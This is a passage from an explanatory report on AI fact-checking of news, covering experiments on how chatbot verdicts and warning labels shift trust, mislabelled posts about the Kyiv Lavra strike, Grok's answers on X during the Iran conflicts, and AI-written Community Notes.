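| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | People who used both | People who chose one |
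|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. Wrong "true" verdicts swayed people less, perhaps because many of the false headlines already seemed doubtful. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust slightly, though its effect on true headlines was inconsistent.

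These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate automatic warnings need to be. A correct "false" verdict removed about 0.8 points of misplaced trust, and a wrong one removed about 1 point of deserved trust. If a point of each matters equally, the break-even formula given earlier, C / (B + C), means that warnings do more good than harm only when precision is above about 55%. The classifier in the earlier example, with 180 correct warnings and 980 wrong ones, would remove about 150 points of misplaced trust and 970 points of deserved trust. A short label would probably have less influence than a conversation, but the 55% threshold wouldn't change if correct and mistaken labels lost influence in the same proportion.

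The chatbots did much better than that classifier because half of the headlines were false. They were also correct about 80–91% of the time, and they could raise trust in true headlines, which a system that only issues warnings can't do directly.

The studies have two weaknesses. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The studies also had no human fact-checker for comparison, so people may have followed the chatbots because of their explanations and links rather than because they were machines. In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment, while human ones did. He and colleagues note, however, that this version of ChatGPT could not search the web.

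Most participants noticed the chatbots' politics, but this made little difference to how much they trusted the headlines. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but the match had no detectable effect on trust in false headlines. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other side. For example, when conservatives checked a true story that was good for Democrats, their trust in it tended to rise less if the chatbot seemed far to the left than if it seemed closer to the centre.

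Politics had more influence on which chatbot people chose. 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This choice affected how many mistakes people saw, because the right-leaning chatbot recognised 80–86% of true headlines as true, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one.

Both chatbots had to consult fact-checkers, so their political leanings affected their sources and tone more than their verdicts. The study by He and colleagues therefore did not test a system whose owner deliberately slants the verdicts. But people followed unintentional mistakes so readily that they would probably follow many slanted verdicts too.

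In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan falsehoods followed by AI verdicts. Citing a source from the participant's own side made the correction more effective when the falsehood also favoured that side. A Republican, for example, might find it hard to dismiss Fox News when it contradicts a story that favours Republicans.

### When people think the machine has taken a side

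If people heed AI because they think it is neutral, they should heed it less once they believe it favors their political opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind over three exchanges.

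Before the conversation, participants saw one of four things:

- no message;
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased;
- a message that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party;
- the same message with facts linking Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to the other party, and a photo of Altman with one of its politicians.

Without a message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the one that added Altman, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned their view was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the strongest one. The general warning made almost no difference, so people seem to mind a machine that favours their opponents much more than one that is imperfect.

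People who read the strongest message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. The effect was similar in both parties, although each read facts linking Altman to the other side. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of this was true. Critics on either side could therefore weaken the same fact-checking system without finding any wrong verdicts.

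This effect is larger than the one He and colleagues found for political match, probably because participants in He's study had to infer the chatbot's politics and nobody told them it was biased against them. A few links can also settle a news headline more easily than a belief about economic policy. Even in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its influence.

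The result matters for platforms because real AI systems have owners, while the warnings in Horne's experiment came from an unnamed AI tool. If Facebook ran the tool, some readers would attribute its warnings to AI and others to Facebook. Among people who distrusted social media, the platform's own warnings did not significantly reduce trust in false posts. Some users already seem to choose an AI system for its politics. According to preliminary research that He and colleagues cite, Republicans on X tend to ask Grok for fact-checks rather than its more neutral rival Perplexity.

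In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, Chua and Han (2026) tested whether an AI model's country affects how people respond to its warnings. They told 139 social media users in Singapore that either a US-based or a China-based model had marked a health story as fake, expecting people to associate American models with openness and Chinese ones with censorship. The two warnings' effects differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Averaged across both warnings, the story's credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54, so the country mattered far less than the warning itself. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through participants' contacts.

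If the discount that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured also applied to labels, labels would be less effective but still useful. In the earlier example, a label cut the number of believers from 40 in 100 to 29, and a 28% weaker label would cut it to about 32. The loss would fall mainly on people who think the system opposes their side, who are often the readers most inclined to believe a false story that favours that side. Openness about the process may help. In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, explaining how the fact-check was done narrowed the gap between partisans in how credible they found the fact-checker.

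## What happens when warnings are wrong, missing or relied on?

A mistaken warning makes people doubt true information, and removing it later doesn't help readers who have already scrolled past. When only some false posts carry warnings, people become slightly more inclined to believe and share the false posts without them. People who let AI check the news may get worse at judging it alone, though there is little evidence for this. Accurate, widely applied warnings can still do more good than harm, but a program that often makes mistakes or misses most false claims might not.

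### A "false" label on a real attack

On 15 June 2026, a Russian drone struck the roof of a cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery in Ukraine's capital. Ten days later, Instagram put a false-information label on a post about the resulting fire by the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site. Facebook put similar labels on other people's posts, including some with authentic photographs and accurate reports. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) describes how Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney, shared news of the damage and was soon told that her post was false. Other Ukrainians in Australia received the same message.

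The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) traces the labels to a genuine fact-check by AFP. The agency had examined three images, two of which supposedly showed photographers positioned near the monastery. Russian propaganda channels used those two to claim that Ukraine had staged the strike. Euronews (2026) found the AI watermark SynthID in both of those images.

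The third image, which showed flames between the cathedral's domes, also appears to carry the watermark. A spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine posted it during the attack after someone sent it to him, and many Ukrainian news outlets, including the Kyiv Independent, republished it.

People at AFP judged the images, and Meta attached their verdict to posts. The labels first appeared on posts containing the third image, then spread to posts without it. Meta told The Kyiv Independent that a technical error had put the ratings on the wrong content, and it removed them. The fault was probably in the software that copies a fact-checker's verdict to matching posts, but Meta's explanation doesn't rule out other causes. There is no sign that an AI model had classified the attack itself as fake.

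Even the labels on posts with the third image were misleading. The picture was probably artificial, but the monastery really had burned. A label that said only "This image may be AI-generated" would have been more accurate, but it might still have made people doubt the fire. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labeling headlines as AI-generated reduces trust in them, even when they are true or written by people. A better label would also have confirmed the fire and linked to an authentic photograph.

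While the ratings were in place, Facebook ranked the posts lower, left them out of recommendations and stopped some from earning money. One Ukrainian academic suspected that Facebook was deliberately suppressing evidence of a Russian war crime. Meta restored the posts but could not recover the readership they had lost.

### How much belief a mistaken verdict destroys

A mistaken warning can make people believe true information less, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. The Kyiv case can't show how large this effect is, because we don't know what readers believed with and without the labels. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an experiment that estimated the effect for fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT.

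The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within both sets, there were four groups:

- a control group saw only the headlines;
- a second group saw ChatGPT's fact-check below every headline;
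- a third group could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-check;
- a fourth group saw fact-checks written by a person.

To produce ChatGPT's answers, the researchers told it they had seen a claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They then classified its replies:

| Headlines | ChatGPT said "true" | Unsure | ChatGPT said "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

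ChatGPT recognised nearly all the false headlines, which is the main thing a warning system has to do. Yet its fact-checks did not improve discernment. The table shows how each group's discernment differed from the control group's, in percentage points:

| Fact-checks | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human, always shown | +18.1 | +9.0 |

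None of the differences for ChatGPT was statistically significant, but some of its individual verdicts did harm. When participants had to see the fact-checks, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, and willingness to share them rose by 10. Its clearest success was an 11-point rise in willingness to share the three true headlines it confirmed.

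The result for unsure verdicts is fragile because it depends on two headlines. In newer experiments, He, Horne and Nevo found the opposite for false headlines. The chatbots' wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT's unsure replies often included phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers could take as mild support, whereas the newer chatbots called such claims "unverifiable" outright.

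The comparison with human fact-checks also makes AI look worse than it should. Every human fact-check opened with a clear, correct verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT was right about only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also collected the human group's data in 2024, a year after the rest, and did not tell these participants that a person had written the fact-checks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of clear, accurate verdicts than about whether people prefer humans to machines.

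Participants who could choose whether to see fact-checks opened slightly more than half of them on average. Those who opened one were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labelled it false. People may have opened fact-checks mainly for stories they already believed and then ignored the answer, so this difference doesn't show that reading a fact-check caused the belief.

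### What a better model would fix

The model was ChatGPT 3.5, tested in March 2023 without web search, and it is badly out of date. Many of its unsure replies cited a lack of information about the event. A current LLM with search could confirm many of those headlines, and the results for human fact-checks suggest that this would help a lot. Nearly all the benefit of human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people became 16 points more likely to believe, while belief in false ones hardly changed. The disappointing average result for ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about today's systems.

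But that benefit depends on showing people "true" verdicts. A platform that only puts warnings on false posts would miss most of it, even with a perfect model.

Better accuracy also makes mistaken verdicts rarer but no less harmful. The chatbots in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments ran on a far stronger model, and they still did considerable damage when they called true claims false. Mistakes could even become more persuasive as models improve, because people who have seen a system get many claims right have less reason to question it. A better model wouldn't help people who read a correct verdict and ignore it, or produce reliable sources for a rumour that began an hour ago.

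Deleting a mistaken label may not repair the damage. False warnings, like false claims, could keep influencing people who accept the correction. A Facebook user might accept that the monastery burned but still remember the photographs as suspicious. This is an analogy with research on ordinary misinformation, so lasting damage is plausible but not established. It is more certain that people who don't see the post again won't know the label has gone. A platform that records who saw a label could send those people a correction.

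### Why unlabelled posts gain credibility

Warnings can also affect posts that don't carry them. If some false posts have labels, a reader may assume that a post without one has passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments.

The first took place in 2017 and involved 5,271 Americans. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. The control group saw no labels. For the others, six of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

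| Headline | No labels shown | Some false headlines labelled |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The warning lowered belief by about 0.03, and its absence raised belief by about 0.01. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because many participants overlooked the label or didn't understand it. Overall, the labels did more good than harm. The average rating of all false headlines fell to 0.208, while that of true headlines rose slightly, so the gap between them widened from 0.310 to 0.334.

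The second experiment, in 2019, used a label that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants were all willing to share political content on social media, and each decided whether to share 16 true and 16 false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of the headlines. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The percentages of false headlines that people would consider sharing were:

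| False headlines | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Without a warning | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

With "FALSE" labels alone, people became more willing to share unlabeled false headlines. Adding "TRUE" labels removed this effect and slightly reversed it. It also increased willingness to share true headlines that carried the new label to 46.0%, from 40.9% in the control group.

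The second experiment reproduced the first one's result with a different label and a different question. But the same team ran both experiments with paid online participants, so independent tests in real feeds would make the finding more secure.

### What the absence of a label tells a reader

David Rand, one of the researchers, calls the readers' inference "perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. A simplified version of the team's mathematical model shows why. Suppose a reader thinks a post has probability p of being true, and expects a share c of false posts to carry a warning. If true posts never carry one, then

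probability that an unlabelled post is true = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

A reader who thinks a post has a 50% chance of being true, and expects warnings on 75% of false posts, should raise that estimate to 80% on seeing no label. If the reader expects warnings on only 10% of false posts, the estimate should rise to just 53%. When true posts are labelled too, a missing label means that nobody has checked the post, so the estimate should stay at 50%.

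Participants' explanations partly support this account. In the first experiment, researchers asked some people in the warning group what a missing label meant, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline. In the second, far fewer people thought so when some true headlines had "TRUE" labels.

The inference becomes harmful when readers overestimate how much the software catches. Suppose a program catches 75% of old rumours but only 10% of new ones. People who have seen it label many old rumours may expect it to catch just as many new ones. They would then raise their confidence that an unlabelled new rumour is true from 50% to 80%, when the correct figure is 53%. Automatic checking could make this mistake more common, because a missing label looks much more like approval once a platform announces that software examines every post.

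Coverage also determines whether warnings reduce the total sharing of false posts. In the second experiment, a warning lowered willingness to share by 13.7 points, and a missing warning raised it by 6.4. If those effects were the same at every level of coverage, the software would need to label more than about 32% of false posts to reduce sharing overall. People would consider sharing 21% of false posts at 75% coverage and 34% at 10% coverage, compared with 30% without labels. This calculation probably overstates the harm at low coverage, because readers who know that labels are rare have little reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

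That conflicts with the need to avoid mistaken warnings, because the methods that raise precision also leave more false posts unlabeled. In the earlier illustration, checking only posts that users question had the lowest coverage, at 36% of false claims, barely above the rough break-even point.

"TRUE" labels would help only if they were reliable on posts that people doubt. Among all posts they would nearly always be right, because nearly all claims are true. But suppose half of the claims that people question are false, and the software recognises 90% of both true and false ones. One in ten of its "TRUE" labels on those claims would then be wrong. A "not checked" notice would remove the same ambiguity without that risk, though the platform would have to test whether readers take it as a warning.

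### When people rely on the checker

Frequent use of an AI fact-checker could also change how people judge claims without it. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a 2026 study from the MIT Media Lab that followed 67 people for four weeks. In each session, participants judged news headlines paired with images, some with an AI chatbot's help and some alone.

Study participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with an AI chatbot than without it. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The researchers classed a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually stopped working things out for themselves and accepted the AI's guidance.

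With only 67 participants, the size of the drop is uncertain. But if individual changes in accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, and a 15-point drop would still be clear. The limited set of headlines may be a bigger concern. The study used only about 50 items, so a few unusually hard ones in the last week could have lowered everyone's score. Participants may also have grown bored. A comparison between the first and fourth weeks can't rule out either explanation unless a second group judges the same items for four weeks without AI.

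If the decline is real, the harm it does depends on how often help is missing. Suppose someone correctly judges 60 of every 100 doubtful posts unaided. A 21% improvement would raise that to about 73, while a 15-point drop would leave the person at 45 when no help was available. The software would then have to cover about 54 of the 100 posts to bring the person back to 60. A reader who sees warnings on one platform but also gets news from private messages and other sites could easily have help with fewer posts than that.

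The study also involved conversations, in which people asked a chatbot for help and discussed the news with it. A label in a feed requires less attention, so readers may learn even less from it, but they may also come to depend on it less than on a chatbot they consult regularly. The results don't show which is more likely.

How the AI helped seemed to matter. Participants later did better on their own when the chatbot had asked guiding questions or gently pushed back as they headed towards a wrong answer, although these methods could slow them down at first. Valdemar Danry, one of the study's lead researchers, told MIT News that there is "a trade-off between speed and effort". Guiding questions could suit a chatbot whose user wants to learn how to check a claim. Someone scrolling through a feed probably won't answer them, so a platform label would have to give its verdict directly and perhaps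 link to the evidence.

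## Do browser plugins and chatbots on request reach people?

Fact-checking plugins have reached few people, and the one whose use is best documented mainly serves professionals. Chatbots have reached far more people. In eight months of 2025, people on X asked two chatbots for about 1.7 million fact-checks in English, and an experiment found that such answers change beliefs. But most people who see a false post never ask about it, and when someone does ask, few others see the answer.

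### What plugins have done

Early plugins relied mainly on where a post came from or how it looked. B.S. Detector, which appeared in 2016, flagged links to websites on a list of unreliable sites. Check-It, the 2019 plugin that combined four signals, also flagged posts. TrustyTweet pointed out features of a tweet that often accompany false news, such as strings of capital letters, and left the reader to decide whether to believe it.

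Newer plugins check the claim itself. OpenErrata underlines the claims on a page that an LLM judged incorrect. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a plugin by a developer named Sallami, in which an LLM searches the web for current information before it answers.

The Verification Plugin, which Milner and colleagues helped build, has more than 140,000 users, but it is a set of tools for journalists and fact-checkers. Of 72 people who answered a survey at the fact-checkers' annual world conference, 61% used it often or very often. They gave its newer text-checking assistant an average of 3.56 out of 5.

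Some of the assistant's hints are weak. Its detector for persuasion techniques scored about 24 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken detections. A professional can ignore a bad hint and try another tool, but an ordinary reader may treat it as a final judgement.

Even if all 140,000 users were ordinary readers, they would equal only 0.06% of the roughly 230 million American accounts active on Facebook in 2020.

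### Who installs a checker, and what it costs them

People who install a fact-checker probably care about accuracy already. In the 2020 Facebook data, 23% of US accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. If 5% of users installed a plugin, all of them from the other 77%, it would cover only about 1.3% of all users' exposure to those sources. If they did half their reading in a phone app, where browser plugins don't run, the figure would fall to about 0.65%.

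A few well-placed users of these tools can help many others. A journalist who catches a fake video may keep it out of a news bulletin, and the moderator of a large Facebook group can remove it. Developers can also build the checker into software that people already use, so that nobody has to look for it. The chatbots on X are the largest test of this approach so far.

Platforms can also break a plugin, deliberately or not, by changing the page code it uses to find posts. The plugin's developers can repair it, but they may have to do so repeatedly. They don't need the platform's permission to display warnings, because the plugin alters only the reader's own copy of the page. Readers can always paste a claim into a separate chatbot, which platforms can't easily prevent, but few people will do that for many posts.

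Privacy is a harder problem. A plugin that sends every post to an LLM gives its operator a record of what the reader sees, which may reveal the reader's politics, religion or health worries. Milner and colleagues' assistant limits this by checking only what the user submits. But it still passes the submitted address to a server, which fetches the page. The page's contents then go to several checking services. A reporter working on a sensitive story might not want to share pages this way.

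IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Comes to X Chat* describes a feature that lets people press and hold a private message to send it to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, for a fact-check. Only the messages they choose go to Grok, but those messages lose their encryption, and the person who wrote them has no say.

Developers can reduce the exposure in several ways, each at a price:

- **Check on the reader's own device.** Check-It's designers took this approach, but the strongest LLMs are far too large for it.
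- **Check only when the reader asks.** Little leaves the device, but the reader has to doubt the post first.
- **Send part of a code.** The plugin turns each post into a short code and sends only the first few characters. The server returns every verdict whose code starts that way, and the plugin picks out the right one without revealing which post it was. Browsers use a similar method to look up dangerous websites. It works only for posts that someone has already checked, and changing one word of a post changes its code.

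### Who asks chatbots, and about what

Asking a chatbot about a post on X takes a few seconds. A user replies to the post, tags Grok and writes something like "is this true?", and Grok answers in a public reply. Users can also ask Perplexity, a rival AI search tool with its own account on X.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) identified 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind made between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events. According to Wack and Warren, a September 2026 revision of the paper gives a lower total of 1,555,275.

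Rand wrote in a summary of the results that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor the party of most of its users.

These figures are some evidence against the worry that only people who already trust fact-checking will use a checker. Republicans trust professional fact-checkers less than Democrats do, yet they used Grok in large numbers. Some of them, however, may have wanted something to use in an argument. When Wack and Warren had an LLM classify a later set of requests, it labeled about 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

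Much less is known about fact-checking in private chatbots. NPR (2025) reported that chatbot companies had not shared data on how often people use chatbots to follow current events. A Reuters Institute survey from June 2025 found that about 7% of people across dozens of countries used AI to get news, but that figure is now old and covers far more than checking claims.

### How good the answers are, and whether people believe them

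Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts and compared the verdicts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok 4, through its developer interface, and fact-checkers | 64% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

The two chatbots on X did significantly worse than the professionals, but the version of Grok available to developers matched them. X could therefore probably have given users better answers with technology it already had. The gap almost disappears in the revised paper, where Grok 3, an older model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with the 59.3% agreement rate between professionals given earlier.

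An agreement rate of 54.5% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the rest. Many of the posts were hard to classify, and a verdict of "partly true" counts as a disagreement with "false". When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, but one said "true" and the other "false" only 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third, at least one presumably gave a mixed or uncertain answer.

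Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers told participants which chatbot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

That fits the finding that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it favours the other party. Hiding the chatbot's name would avoid the split, but on X the answers come from an account named Grok, and many users know Elon Musk owns the company behind it.

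### Grok during the Iran conflicts

War is very hard for a chatbot to fact-check because people have urgent questions before anyone has reliable answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined roughly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation or verification.

One AI-generated video, which supposedly showed the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to ask Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

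Two people who asked the same question could therefore come away with opposite beliefs. Asking five times and taking the majority answer would cut a 31% error rate to about 18% if the errors were independent, but they probably weren't, because every answer came from the same model looking at the same video. Better evidence helped more. Once the Community Note appeared, Grok's answers cited it 67 times as grounds for calling the video inauthentic, though they still occasionally described the footage as looking real.

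Grok did better on a written claim. A post saying that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel drew more than four million views. DFRLab read over 170 of Grok's replies about it, and every one said that Grok could not verify the claim.

The same problems returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million that day, from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. On 5 March, Musk encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

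Three days later, Grok's replies to users misidentified a fire at Glasgow Central Station as a burning building in Tel Aviv. Grok also wrongly identified a genuine video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer in light of a Community Note, but Grok repeated the mistake.

Grok's worst errors concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed at least 160 people, most of them children. Some users claimed that footage of the aftermath came from older attacks in other countries, and Grok at times agreed. It attributed videos of the school to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, and RTÉ reports that it also placed the footage in Kabul. Someone asking in good faith could have concluded that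 a real massacre was propaganda.

Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, also found that the language of a question could change the answer. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of falling missiles, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question. He recommends avoiding questions such as "Is this real?", although that is what most people want to know, and asking Grok only to describe what is visible or to read any text.

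Grok improved when it could find a professional fact-check. Factnameh traced key footage to the school in Minab within hours, and Grok began to cite it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies, across 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19 publishes Factnameh's work. It counted only replies that named Factnameh, so the count shows that Grok can spread a fact-check widely but not how often Grok was right.

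Some fact-checkers make it harder for chatbots to use their work by blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

Other chatbots made similar mistakes. Full Fact put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing its fact-checks and again afterwards. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several concerned the Iran war. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims in a later test on its website. By then, however, Full Fact's articles would have been online for Gemini to find.

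These reports show Grok at its weakest because they come from people who were looking for mistakes, mostly about pictures and videos from an ongoing war. Only 5% of the requests that Wack and Warren studied were about whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% were about whether a stated claim was true. Chatbots did fairly well when NPR and NewsGuard questioned them about foreign propaganda, including Iran's, but some of those stories had been circulating for months. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) strongly advises against relying on Grok for fast-moving news or war footage, but notes that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

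### Doubts about true posts

Unlike most warning systems, a chatbot that answers questions can tell people that a post is true. To learn how often people need that, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". Among the posts on which it gave a firm verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true.

The researchers relied on Grok's verdicts, so they asked Perplexity to judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two chatbots could share mistakes, but only a very large number of shared mistakes would overturn the basic finding that people often doubt true claims.

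Other systems rarely confirm a true claim. Across 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Community Notes contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's scoring code excludes these notes from display, however highly people rate them. Contributors still wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked these notes helpful 61% of the time, compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading.

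Wisconsin Watch, a professional organisation, answers questions that readers send in, and about 74% of its verdicts in the researchers' data were "true". This suggests that "true" verdicts are rare elsewhere largely because fact-checkers choose claims that look false.

Chatbots that check posts on request may be most useful for confirming true ones. People who already doubt a false post gain little from hearing that it is false, but a chatbot can correct their mistake when they doubt a true one. In the experiment that compared ChatGPT's fact-checks with human ones, nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines.

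A confirmation is more useful if the reader can check it, but only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest cited nothing.

### Readers who never ask

A request-only system does not help a reader who believes a false post and sees no reason to question it. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 readers believed a false post, and a typical warning label reduced that number to 29. Without the label, 40 would still believe the post even if the other 60 all asked a chatbot that never made a mistake.

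Some people who believe a false claim do ask for a fact-check, perhaps hoping for confirmation, as participants in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* seemed to do. But those participants were taking a survey that put a button for ChatGPT's verdict under every item. On X, the fake airport video drew about one fact-check request for every 19,000 views.

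People who didn't ask the question can also read a chatbot's public answer, but few do. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If each of Grok's 312 replies about the airport video had received 44 views, the total would have been about 14,000, or 0.2% of the video's views. Replies under such a popular post probably got more views than that, but they would have needed hundreds of times as many to match the video.

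The answers also tend to come late. Grok itself is fast, and in Wack and Warren's data it typically replied in 59 seconds. The delay comes from waiting for someone to ask. Bobek and colleagues measured the median time from the original post to each of these events, for the posts on which it happened:

| Event | Time after the post |
|---|---|
| A user asks Grok to verify it | 6 hours |
| Someone first requests a Community Note | 7.5 hours |
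| Someone first writes a note | 10 hours |
| A note first earns "helpful" status | 21 hours |

Grok is still much quicker than Community Notes, and it covers far more posts. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample ever displayed a Community Note. But software that checked every post as it appeared could save most of those first six hours.

Bobek and colleagues describe Grok's adoption as shallow, because 76.8% of the users in their data asked only once. That share is probably too high, because they collected only a sample of Grok's replies, and many of the users who appear once may have asked regularly. DFRLab reported that Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days of June 2025. At that rate, the sample would contain roughly 2% of Grok's replies, and about 90% of the people who had asked ten times and appeared in the sample would appear only once.

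Wack and Warren note that Grok now answers only X's paying subscribers when demand is high. Demand is likely to peak during breaking news, so other users may lose access when they most need it.

Asking chatbots may also reduce the effort people put into warnings that everyone can see. A study by Zhou and Hou, described by Indicator, used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, Community Notes had fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected. Three months is a short period from which to project a trend, and something else could have caused the shortfall.

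Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. This doesn't rule out a general loss of interest among contributors. If people do ask Grok instead of writing notes, they get an answer sooner, but everyone else who sees the post may not get one.

A platform could use the questions people ask its chatbot to help warn everyone else who sees the same post. Mantzarlis has built a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests to Grok, reasoning that a burst of requests is a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. X could send such posts straight to human reviewers or to the AI programs that now propose Community Notes.

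## What happened when AI began writing notes on X?

About nine months after X began letting AI programs propose Community Notes, the programs were writing more than half of the notes X displayed. Raters like the AI notes at least as much as human ones, and X displays far more notes than before. But human raters still decide which notes appear, and they rarely agree on the most divisive claims, so many false posts about elections still carry no note.

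In the earlier illustration, having software flag posts and people review the flags gave the best mix of precision and coverage. Community Notes has become the largest real-world test of this approach.

### How the bridging algorithm chooses notes

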